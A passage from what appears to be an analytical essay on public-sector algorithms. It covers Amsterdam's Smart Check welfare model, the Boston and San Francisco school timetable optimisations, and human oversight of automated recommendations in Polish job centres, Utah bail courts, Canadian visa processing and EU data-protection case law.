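Since the pilot went badly, it is tempting to treat the whole case as a technical failure. But the Participation Council had advised against the project two months before the first bias test and a year before the pilot. Sorting the objections shows how much a better model could have achieved:

| Objection | Would better results have answered it? |
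|---|---|
| The model flags too many people | Yes |
| It wrongly flags some groups more often than others | For the groups and the measure that the city tests, but not for every combination of groups |
| The data processing is out of proportion to the benefit | In part, because the benefit would grow but the city would still process every applicant's data |
| The city had no democratic mandate for the project | No |
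| Data on past behaviour are no basis for judging what citizens will do | No |
| The city should look for people who miss out on benefits they are entitled to | No |

Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher threshold would easily have solved the first problem but not the bias. The objection about proportion is harder to classify. The council wrote in its letter that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city could reply that Smart Check looked for all kinds of incorrect applications, including honest mistakes, so it could find more than 3 percent. The council could answer that someone who made an honest mistake needs help with a form, not an investigation. More accurate predictions would not settle this disagreement.

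The complaint about democratic control needed a different remedy. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to run the pilot. She thought they were informing the council instead of asking it. A council debate in 2019 would have taken very little effort, and if the council had voted in favour, the objection would have been much weaker, even with the same model.

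Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because earlier scandals had made its members too afraid of another one. Even if he is right, the council's refusal belonged in the public record, with the city's reasons for overruling it. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists more equal treatment, greater effectiveness and better proportionality as advantages of the model. It does not mention that the council had called the project disproportionate and asked the city to stop.

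Stopping the project also needs a justification. The team had tested the caseworkers' own selection and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city has gone back to this process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replies that recipients had always called the project discriminatory. She wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and with its distrust of claimants. Both can be right, and if they are, the city still has to answer the objection about its caseworkers. It has promised a report on human bias and postponed it several times.

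The case is better evidence than New York's fire stations that some objections do not depend on a model's quality, because the council raised them before anyone knew how well the model worked. The city went ahead despite the objections and gave up only when it could not rule out discrimination, so the case doesn't show that such objections can stop a project. A successful pilot might well have led to permanent use.

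### Whose acceptance to measure

It matters whom a city asks when it wants to know whether people would accept such a system. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two, participants read that an AI program would decide a benefit claim some weeks faster than a public servant but would wrongly reject more claims. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Some answered for themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

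| | United States, February 2022 | Britain, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, representative by age, sex and ethnicity | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Usual waiting time | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time saved by the program | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks |
| Additional wrongful rejections | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% |
| Additional rejections accepted for each week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
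| Claimants' average preference, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' error in predicting claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' error in predicting non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low, not significant |

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, at every combination of speed and accuracy. The difference was modest, ranging from almost nothing to 13 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants failed to predict it, even though British participants earned three pence for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants who had previously claimed other benefits or knew a claimant did not predict noticeably better.

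In the third experiment, in December 2024, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave wrongful rejections 9 percent less weight. Greater fear of mistakes therefore does not explain their reluctance. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. If so, a survey that covers only speed and accuracy leaves out some of what matters to them.

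Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The British data clearly support this, but the American data are more mixed, since both groups made significant errors in the first experiment. In the third, claimants correctly judged how much non-claimants cared about speed, but their estimates of how much non-claimants cared about accuracy were further off than non-claimants' estimates for claimants. All three experiments support the safer conclusion that non-claimants are unreliable stand-ins for claimants.

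In the British experiment, the researchers also told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant if the program rejected their claim. These participants believed it, but their preferences did not differ significantly from the others'. The information slightly increased trust, according to the Max Planck Society's public summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). A sentence about a hypothetical appeal is a weak test, and people might value a real procedure that had once restored their benefits. Still, a city cannot assume that an appeal form will win over people who object to the system itself.

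An overall average can hide claimants' views. If a fifth of a sample are claimants and their average is 5.9 points lower than everyone else's, the overall average is only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. An official who designs the system to suit the average citizen will in effect design it for people who will never apply. The analyst should report the two groups separately and recruit additional claimants, because a representative survey of a thousand people would include only about two hundred. Taxpayers have a legitimate interest in the system's cost, but their approval cannot replace that of the people whose claims it may wrongly reject.

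Surveys can also check whether representatives share the views of the people they represent. Van der Vliet recalls that everyone on the Participation Council opposed Smart Check. The British participants, about half of them claimants, leaned only slightly towards public servants, averaging 45 out of 100, when the program was equally fast and accurate. The council may therefore have opposed Smart Check more firmly than the city's roughly 35,000 recipients did. But choosing whom to investigate for fraud is more threatening than deciding a claim quickly, so recipients may have felt just as strongly. The city could have put the council's three objections to a few hundred recipients and asked what else was wrong with the plan.

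## Putting the trade-offs before those affected: school timetables in Boston and San Francisco

Amsterdam's Participation Council had one plan to judge. An analyst can also compute several solutions and show people what they would lose under each. The Boston and San Francisco school districts differed in how far they did this when setting start times for all their schools, although the researchers Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin worked on both timetables. Boston withdrew its timetable in December 2017, about two weeks after publishing it, while San Francisco's took effect in 2021.

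### Why the schools depend on one another

In Boston a school bus carries students for one school at a time, but it can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. Suppose a high school and two elementary schools each need ten buses. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs thirty buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 and the distances are short, ten buses are enough, but one school has to start at 7:30.

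In many American districts, teenagers start school earliest. Puberty shifts the body clock so that they cannot fall asleep early, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that their school day start no earlier than 8:30. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, report that 74 percent of Boston's high school students started before 8:00. Most of the city's start times dated from 1990, when the district promised to rotate schools between early and late slots every five years, but it never did. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later. Moving the high schools to a later slot would mean giving other schools the early one or paying for more buses, and transport already accounted for more than a tenth of the district's budget.

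### From bus routes to a timetable

Bertsimas and colleagues began with an algorithm for the routes, which works in four steps:

1. For each school, assign students to bus stops within walking distance, using few stops.
2. Join the stops into trips, adding stops until the bus is full or a student would ride too long. Repeat this with random starting stops, then select trips that cover every stop with few buses.
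3. Keep several solutions for each school, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
4. Choose one solution per school for the whole district at once, so that buses can go on from one school to the next, and write a schedule for each bus.

Most of the gain comes from the fourth step. Shorter trips may require more buses at one school, but each bus is then free sooner to serve another. In tests, computing two solutions per school and choosing among them jointly gave results 20 percent better than taking the best solution for each school separately.

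Nobody could run this algorithm for every possible timetable. With three start times to choose from, 120 schools have 3¹²⁰ timetables, or about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷, which matches the number that Boston officials gave the press. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore replaced the true cost of transport with a simpler stand-in. For each pair of schools and each pair of start times, they calculated how easily one bus could make a trip for the first school and then one for the second, with little waiting or empty driving. If school S starts at time t_S, the cost of a timetable is

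Σ c(S, t_S) + Σ c(S, t_S, S′, t_S′)

where the first sum covers single schools and the second covers pairs. Other goals fit the same form. For example, the analyst can make c(S, t_S) high whenever S is a high school and t_S is before 8:00. Each goal gets a weight, and the model adds them up.

Even small problems of this kind can be too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers used local search. The program starts from some timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while the others stay fixed, and repeats until the timetable stops improving.

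Such a search can get stuck. Suppose schools A and B can each start at 7:30 or 8:30, and B's students live near A. If A starts first, a bus leaving A soon reaches its first stop for B, and the two schools need 10 buses. They need 14 if B starts first and 20 if both start at the same time. A search that starts from the timetable with B first and moves one school at a time will stay there, because either move raises the number to 20. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting points. With these restarts, moving one school at a time gave nearly optimal results on synthetic data.

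### Boston adopts the routes and then a timetable

In 2016 the district began asking residents what they wanted from school buses and start times. It held 17 meetings and received about 10,000 survey responses. Four aims emerged: later starts for high schools, earlier dismissal for elementary schools, suitable times for schools with many special-needs students, and savings to spend in classrooms. The district was to pursue all four equitably. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review that officials had considered and set aside another aim, "minimizing overall change in the system".

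Because of this omission, the model did not favor keeping a school's current start time. Two timetables with the same score on the chosen aims counted as equally good, even if one moved every school by an hour and the other moved none. The analyst could have penalized changes by adding w × |t_S − t⁰_S| to the formula's first sum, where t⁰_S is the school's current start time and w is the weight given to each minute of change.

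The researchers won the district's contest for a routing method in 2017. Their algorithm could serve the schools with 530 buses instead of the 650 in the plans staff had drawn by hand. To ease the transition, the district removed only 50 buses that autumn. It saved about $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

On 6 December 2017, the School Committee unanimously approved a new policy on start times. The policy set priorities, and the district published the times for each school the following evening. According to Sleep Review, 105 of the 125 schools would change. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* gives the median change as one hour, and 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. The plan did what the district had asked for:

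| Share of students | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |

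Superintendent Tommy Chang presented the figures on race at a School Committee meeting on 13 December, where more than 80 people had signed up to complain. He withdrew the timetable on 22 December. In his letter, in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he admitted that the timetable disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended. The city gave up further savings that various sources put at $12 million to $18 million a year.

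### What the objectors said

Many parents objected to how the new times would change their day. One elementary school would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10. In WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), a lawyer with a child there said that his five-year-old would sometimes have to spend eleven hours at school, and that the extra care could cost parents thousands of dollars. WGBH (2017) reports that a single mother of five said at the meeting that she could not afford after-school care even under the old timetable. The model included the savings on buses but not what families would spend on childcare.

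Some parents pointed out that the plan did not follow the district's own priorities. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other students through high school, had two claims to a good start time, but the district moved its start from 8:30 to 7:15. One three-year-old there travelled with a nurse and a feeding tube, and her family already needed almost two hours to get ready.

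Others disputed the evidence. Chang had cited "an abundance of research" supporting earlier starts for elementary schools, but at the meeting he and the committee acknowledged that there was little research on starting young children so early.

The consultation also drew criticism. Most parents in the district's survey had wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30. "You asked us what we wanted," one mother told the committee, "and you went ahead with what you wanted." The survey had reached poorer families less well, since response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students.

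The local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and two other groups called the outcome itself unfair. They argued in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* that equal start times do not have equal effects. Parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so an early dismissal is harder for them to manage. Suppose 48 percent of children in each of two groups start before 8:00, and 30 percent of the families in one group but 60 percent in the other cannot arrange afternoon care. The plan then leaves 14 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second without care, although both groups have the same share of early starts.

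The table supports another of their complaints. The plan closed the racial gap in early starts by giving early starts to more elementary students in every group, including black students, though the increase was largest for white students. Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) gives a much more favorable figure: about 54 percent of students in each major group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, more than before. The civil rights groups calculated that over two thirds of black and Latino elementary students would start outside those hours. Both figures can be right because Goodman's includes the high school students who were moving to better times.

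Joichi Ito, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood what it was designed to optimise. This may be true of some parents, but the civil rights groups had read the district's equity analysis and rejected its measure of equity. They also supported later starts for high schools, so better publicity for that aim would not have persuaded them.

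### Why the bus routes survived

Boston kept the routing algorithm, which the researchers behind the timetable had also built for the district. Parents were no better able to check its calculations than the timetable's. Distrust of algorithms therefore cannot be the whole reason for the revolt against the timetable, although the petition asked for decisions based on "community input and not an MIT algorithm".

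The new routes changed most families' lives much less than the new timetable would have, since the average ride was no longer than before. The district had cut only 50 of the 120 buses that the algorithm could have saved, whereas it tried to introduce the whole timetable at once. Staff could also correct the routes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) describes the algorithm's output as a base that human planners adjust while still talking to drivers, principals and parents.

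Routing can also fail badly. In 2023 the schools of Louisville, Kentucky, introduced bus routes from a software company, and the first day went so wrong that the superintendent had to explain it publicly. According to Fortune (2023), he said that thousands of stops had been added since the company delivered the routes, and that the district had not allowed drivers enough extra time for them. Unlike the old schedule, the new one had no room for such errors.

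### San Francisco explores its options

A 2019 California law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, and San Francisco had to comply by July 2022. In December 2020, while its students were learning from home, the district asked Delarue for help. He, Martin and Zhen Lian describe the work in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, published in *Management Science*. The new timetable covered all 133 schools, which had more than 50,000 students.

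Delarue's view of the task had changed since Boston. In 2019 he and his co-authors had hoped that algorithms would let leaders follow "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of interest groups. But residents who agree on a list of aims may still disagree about how much of one aim to give up for another. UVA Darden, his business school, quotes him as saying that controlling bus costs is important, but that it is more important that people who know how the district works can explore what is possible and what they want.

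The researchers therefore looked for timetables that were good enough. They used an even simpler estimate of transport costs, which cut the time needed to compute a timetable from the 30 minutes it took in Boston to tens of seconds. This produced a few thousand good timetables, which officials could search through a Google spreadsheet. They ticked the constraints they cared about and saw the best timetables that met them. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), officials could compare the effects on transport costs, community preferences and existing routines.

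The study also gives a theoretical reason for working this way. Researchers must learn the aims from officials, who rely on them to compute timetables, so each side keeps waiting for the other. In the study's mathematical model, making the two sides less dependent on each other helps more than making either faster. If each "what if?" question takes a week to answer, ten take ten weeks however good the algorithm is, but with the spreadsheet officials could ask all ten in an afternoon.

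It is less clear how much families took part. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) write in *Let's Have a Conversation* that principals and parents explored the options alongside administrators, but UVA Darden and INFORMS mention only policymakers and district leaders. The district surveyed elementary school families in spring 2022, eight months after the new times took effect.

The district chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, to replace the earlier 19. SFUSD (2021), the district's announcement, lists the changes for 127 schools, of which 48 kept their time, 64 moved by less than an hour and 15 moved by an hour or more. The district predicted savings of about $3 million a year, and the later study puts them at over $5 million.

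The survey went to elementary and K–8 families and staff, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. The study gives the survey's size as about 27,000 people, but *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student analysis of the survey, used 6,304 responses, so 27,000 may be the number of people invited. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). It was 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents.

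Those who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, those who got their second 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. The overall average depends largely on how many people got their first choice. If everyone who answered belongs to one of these groups, between 39 and 63 percent did. The question was about the start times, so the answers do not show whether those who did not get their first choice thought the district had decided fairly.

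### What the comparison can prove

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Find the timetable with the best weighted total | Find thousands of good timetables and let officials search them |
| Properties sought | Later high schools, earlier elementary dismissal, suitable times for special needs, savings, equity | Compliance with state law, affordable buses, shared planning time for teachers, limited disruption |
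| Computation | About 30 minutes per timetable | Tens of seconds |
| Data | Detailed routes for nearly 30,000 bused students, survey of preferences | A simpler estimate of transport costs, about 3,500 bused students |
| Consultation | Residents, about aims, before the timetable existed | Officials, about actual timetables; families surveyed afterwards |
| Schools that changed | 84% | 62% |
| Median change | One hour | 15 to 30 minutes for all schools, 40 to 50 for those that changed |
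| Notice | Nine months | Twelve weeks |

The table does not show that the spreadsheet made the difference, because the cities differed in other ways. San Francisco's officials could point to a state law that required later starts, while Boston's had chosen the reform themselves. Families in San Francisco had lived without their usual school routine for over a year. The city also had a much smaller transport problem, judging by the contract figures cited in *Access at Risk*, by Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco. Many of its schools already started at one of the three times. Any of these differences could explain why the change was smaller or why people put up with it. More notice and wider consultation cannot explain it, since Boston's families had more of both.

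Experience in other districts suggests that a new timetable can survive without consultation, which may not produce agreement in any case. Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* describes Kanawha County in West Virginia, which changed its times in 2018, apparently without formally inviting comments from parents. It kept the new times despite complaints, though a board member later regretted not asking. Saint Paul in Minnesota discussed changing its times for years, tried later starts at two high schools and built in a long transition. About half the families in its earlier surveys opposed early elementary starts, but the district approved them.

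Drossman and colleagues provide more direct evidence that exploring solutions helps people find what they want. They had language models play principals, parents and others with a stake in a simplified, ten-school version of the San Francisco problem. Each simulated person had preferences hidden from the software agent that proposed timetables. The agent found the person's best timetable in 65 percent of the conversations, but in only 17 percent of cases when the person explained everything in a single message. This suggests that Boston asked its questions too early, before people had a timetable to react to. But each conversation served one person with fixed preferences, so the experiment cannot show how to settle a conflict between a high school student and a parent of a six-year-old.

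### Showing a district its choices

No tool can remove that conflict, so somebody has to decide how to resolve it. An analyst can make sure that the people who make the decision and the people it affects see the same options. A public notice might contain this table for the three schools at the start of this section, with 900 students at the high school and 400 at the first elementary school. Boston's savings of $5 million from 50 buses suggest that each bus costs about $100,000 a year.

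| | High school | First elementary | Second elementary | Buses | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current times | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 10 | 900 teenagers go on starting too early |
| Swap two schools | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 10 | 400 children start an hour earlier, and their parents need afternoon care |
| Buy more buses | 8:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 20 | The district has $1 million a year less for classrooms |

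The researchers explored tens of thousands of such trade-offs for Boston's officials, and the district picked one, but families saw only the result. With a table like this, a parent could have argued for spending part of the savings on after-school care, or for moving only some of the schools in the first year.

The column on losers should include more than a count of children. The civil rights groups' objection would have come up earlier if the district had estimated, for each option, how many families could not arrange childcare and what those families earned. The district could have asked a sample of parents at each school, in their own languages, instead of relying on those who answer surveys.

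People should also be able to ask what an exception would cost. For the Henderson School, the analyst could have fixed the start time at 8:30, run the program again and reported how many more buses the district would need. If the answer had been two, the committee could have decided whether the exception was worth $200,000 a year. WBUR found that the district offered families after-school programmes, letters to their employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to recalculate an individual school's start time.

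Residents can also help set the weights. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) uses feedback from residents and policymakers to decide which goals to optimise and how important each should be. It leaves open whose feedback counts most when people disagree.

The final choice should rest with a body that the losers can hold to account. Boston's School Committee may not have been such a body, because the mayor appointed its members. In Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*, a co-founder of the parents' group that fought the timetable complains that the committee did not seem accountable to families. The committee had also voted on the priorities a day before the public saw the times. If it had voted after families had seen several timetables, with each member's reasons on record, parents at the Henderson School would have known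 who decided that their children should start at 7:15, and why.

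## Automated recommendations to officials and professionals

Boston's timetable was a single recommendation that parents could argue about before it took effect. Courts, job centres and visa offices receive a separate recommendation for each case, and the people concerned may never learn of it.

### What automation removes

An analyst who advises one delivery firm can add a forgotten lunch stop when the dispatcher asks about it, but the dispatcher cannot question routing software in this way. If a street market closes a road one morning, the software still applies the speeds and constraints that its designers chose long before. The dispatcher can ignore the recommended route, but the designers will not learn of the problem unless someone reports it.

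A scoring system in Polish job centres shows how much such earlier choices can matter. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used it to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software added up points for 24 items, including age, gender and length of unemployment. The labour ministry had set the points and thresholds to put about 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others, and it later changed these targets to 70 and 15 percent. The result looked to a clerk like an assessment of one person, but it also depended on how many people the ministry wanted in each profile.

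### Between designer and user

Bellenguez and colleagues argue that responsibility can get lost between the people who design such software and the people who use it. Designers have to set rules in advance, so they can deal with the general case but not with one driver on a given morning. Users know the particular cases from hearing complaints and trying different responses, and they could not state everything they have learned as a rule. Bellenguez and colleagues compare this knowledge to Aristotle's practical wisdom. Each side may then assume that the other has dealt with a problem. For example, the designer may leave drivers' fatigue to the dispatcher, who knows the drivers, while the dispatcher assumes that any tour the software proposes already allows for it.

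They also expect users to become worse at judging exceptions, which they call "ethical deskilling". Experienced dispatchers stop practising, and new ones never learn. Since they all see the problem through the same software, they are also less likely to notice that the model no longer fits. Bellenguez and colleagues mention the social isolation of lorry drivers, which has grown with digital management systems. Despite much testimony and research, most such software still gives managers no direct way to take isolation into account.

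The argument about skill is plausible, but Bellenguez and colleagues offer no measurements. A client could collect some by giving users a few cases each month without a recommendation and checking whether they still notice the exceptions. Giving users more control is only a partial remedy. Bellenguez and colleagues concede that even if designers add an indicator of fatigue, a manager may decide that other things matter more.

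The division of responsibility is easier to fix. The designer can list what the model ignores, such as fatigue and street markets, and the firm can name the person who checks each item. If nobody is willing to check an item, the firm finds out before deliveries begin.

### Clerks who rarely said no

Governments often rely on the user of an algorithm to catch errors that its designer missed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All 41 are based on the assumption that people can recognise bad advice.

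Evidence from Polish job centres supports Tsoukiàs's view that people rarely contest automated recommendations. Clerks made the final decision, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in early statistics they overrode the system's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. A later figure was still below 4 percent. The clerks didn't necessarily believe in the system, since in an official evaluation 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed.

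AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mainly to clerks' lack of time and their fear that supervisors might question a decision later. The software also made disagreement harder, because clerks had to give a reason only when they disagreed with it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022) that clerks also worked around the system without openly correcting it. Some chose answers on the form based on the profile they would produce. The official records would count such a case as agreement, so the override rate understates how often clerks disagreed.

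These causes have little to do with a general human tendency to trust computers. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, groups the influences on clerks under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An employer can change several of these influences, for example by giving clerks more time or by asking them for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where they agree with the recommendation.

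### Judges who often said no

Many American courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. The assessment uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Local rules then convert the scores into a recommendation on release.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a randomised trial in four Utah counties. Chance determined for each defendant whether the judge would see the assessment. The researchers calculated the recommendation in both groups, so they could also count how often judges agreed with advice they had never seen. They analysed 9,855 cases, using only each person's first arrest during the study. Their figures imply these rates:

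| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail, among cases with a recommendation to release | 80% | 72% |
| Judge released, among cases with a recommendation against release | 15% | 16% |
| Decision matched the recommendation, among all cases | 42% | 48% |

Judges who saw a recommendation to release someone without bail departed from it in almost three quarters of cases, so Tsoukiàs's claim doesn't hold for them.

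In the first column, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 48 percent of the time, only six points more than the 42 percent they would have agreed with anyway. An office that knows only how often its staff follow the advice can't tell whether the advice influences them. Staff may agree in 95 percent of cases because they defer to the software, or because most cases are easy.

The two countries differ in too many ways for us to tell why the judges were more independent. Judges have more authority than job-centre clerks, and the Utah recommendations were much more lenient than the judges' usual decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal courts, most of it American. They also found that judges often override the advice, and that it has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

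### Whether departures improve decisions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions that are often confused: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it. A tool can do well on the first two and fail on the third, for example because judges ignore it. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, had complained that researchers studied whether recommendations were biased but overlooked whether they helped people decide better.

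Green is mostly pessimistic about human oversight of algorithms. In the studies he reviews, people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and they tend to be harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His criticism of judges also depends partly on a value judgement. Someone who puts more weight on preventing crime may not object to all the additional detentions, although the racial difference is harder to defend.

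The Utah figures show why this question is difficult to answer. When judges saw a recommendation to release, 11.8 percent of the defendants they released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.8 percent of those for whom they set bail. The difference could be because the judges picked out riskier people whom the score had missed, or because bail itself made things worse, for instance by causing people to lose their jobs while in jail.

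Imai and colleagues clarify the problem by sorting defendants into four groups. Some would not be arrested again whatever the judge did. Some would be arrested either way. For some, bail would prevent a new arrest, and for others it would cause one. Suppose judges set bail for 100 people against the recommendation, and 14 are arrested again:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
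| Not arrested either way | 80 | 84 |
| Arrested either way | 10 | 10 |
| Bail prevents an arrest | 6 | 2 |
| Bail causes an arrest | 4 | 4 |
| Arrests with bail | 14 | 14 |
| Arrests without bail | 16 | 12 |

In the first case the departures prevented two arrests, and in the second they caused two. The court would observe the same 14 arrests in both cases. A conventional risk score doesn't help, because it estimates only what happens without bail. Imai and colleagues propose scores that compare outcomes under each decision and let the court state how bad it considers, for example, an unnecessary detention. To estimate these scores, they must assume they have recorded everything that influenced the judge.

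This assumption is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere because the judges held no hearing and the researchers had the same documents as the judges. The judges decided from a file with the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and any criminal records they looked up. A judge who departed from the recommendation therefore often did so on the word of the police, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. A defendant could object to that regardless of its effect on arrests.

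### Four levels of accountability in Canada's visa system

Someone who wants to challenge a recommendation needs to know how it came about. Tsoukiàs distinguishes four levels of accountability. At the first, someone can trace precisely what the algorithms did. At the second, the people concerned can get an explanation they can use. At the third, someone can give the ultimate reasons for a particular result and reproduce it from the same input. The fourth concerns systems that change as they learn, so nobody can guarantee the same result twice. Tsoukiàs asks what explanation or justification would be satisfactory in a dispute about such a system, and leaves the question open.

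Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. For some simple applications, the software also decides that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks for other grounds to keep the person out and can reconsider eligibility. Only officers can refuse an application. The department does not show them the sorting rules or the system's analysis, to guard against the deference seen in Poland.

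Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the department's published impact assessment and an outside review of the model with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Applied to their findings, the four levels give this picture:

| Level | Inside the department | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Good: the model is a decision tree, with audit trails and a log of changes | Poor: many of these records are not public |
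| Explaining | Good: the reviewers called the approach "simple and clear" | Poor: refusal letters give general grounds, and applicants guess at the criteria |
| Reasons and replication | Possible if the department keeps every version of the model | No evident way to ask for either |
| Justifying without replication | An officer can decide the case afresh | Little help while the application is still waiting |

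The reviewers had recommended that the department try more complex models, but it kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. This is partly why the department did well on tracing.

The third level is harder to reach than it looks. The reviewers endorsed retraining the model every three months, so an application from March might be put in a different category in July. Replication therefore requires keeping old versions of the model as well as old files. The reviewers also remarked that refusals were a small class in the data, which suggests that the model learned from earlier decisions. If it did, the ultimate reasons are weak too, because the model could show that a file resembles files that officers approved before, but not that those officers were right.

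Applicants' difficulties begin at the second level. One Reddit user described a friend who had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours and received a refusal that cited insufficient finances. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. An officer made that decision, and the applicant cannot know whether the sorting system played any part in it. The department also uses Chinook, an Excel-based tool that condenses files for officers, and lawyers have linked it to generic refusals. An assessment of the sorting system alone doesn't cover this combination of tools.

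The assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", since the software can approve applications but not refuse them. Das and colleagues object that this ignores the effects of waiting. Applicants wrote about weddings, job offers and a mother who wanted her parents with her for a birth in November. Das and colleagues add that automation mainly speeds up applications that were already simple.

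Their evidence supports the point about explanation better than the one about delay. Of the 3,227 posts they collected, only about 160 (5 percent) belonged to topics specific to visitor visas. Such posts can show what confuses applicants, but not whether the system made anyone wait longer. If approving simple cases automatically frees officers for the others, everyone may wait less. The department could check this by comparing waiting times for each category before and after the system was introduced. It could also compare them by nationality, since many applicants suspect that their passport affects the result.

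### When a recommendation counts as a decision

The distinction between recommendations and decisions has legal consequences. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by law, subject to safeguards. Green points out that, read literally, such rules can be avoided through any nominal human involvement, so a clerk who clicked "accept" on every recommendation would be enough.

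The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no one to turn to, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court largely closed this gap, which Bellenguez and colleagues describe, for credit scores.

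How much an organisation relies on a score is an empirical question, and override rates can be evidence. The Utah trial suggests caution in interpreting these rates, since people may agree with a score they have never seen. Comparing decisions about applicants with similar circumstances but different scores would be more convincing.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), the Court decided in 2025 what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or data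 protection authority, which then weighs the interests. In Tsoukiàs's terms, the Court requires the second level and does not accept the first as a substitute.

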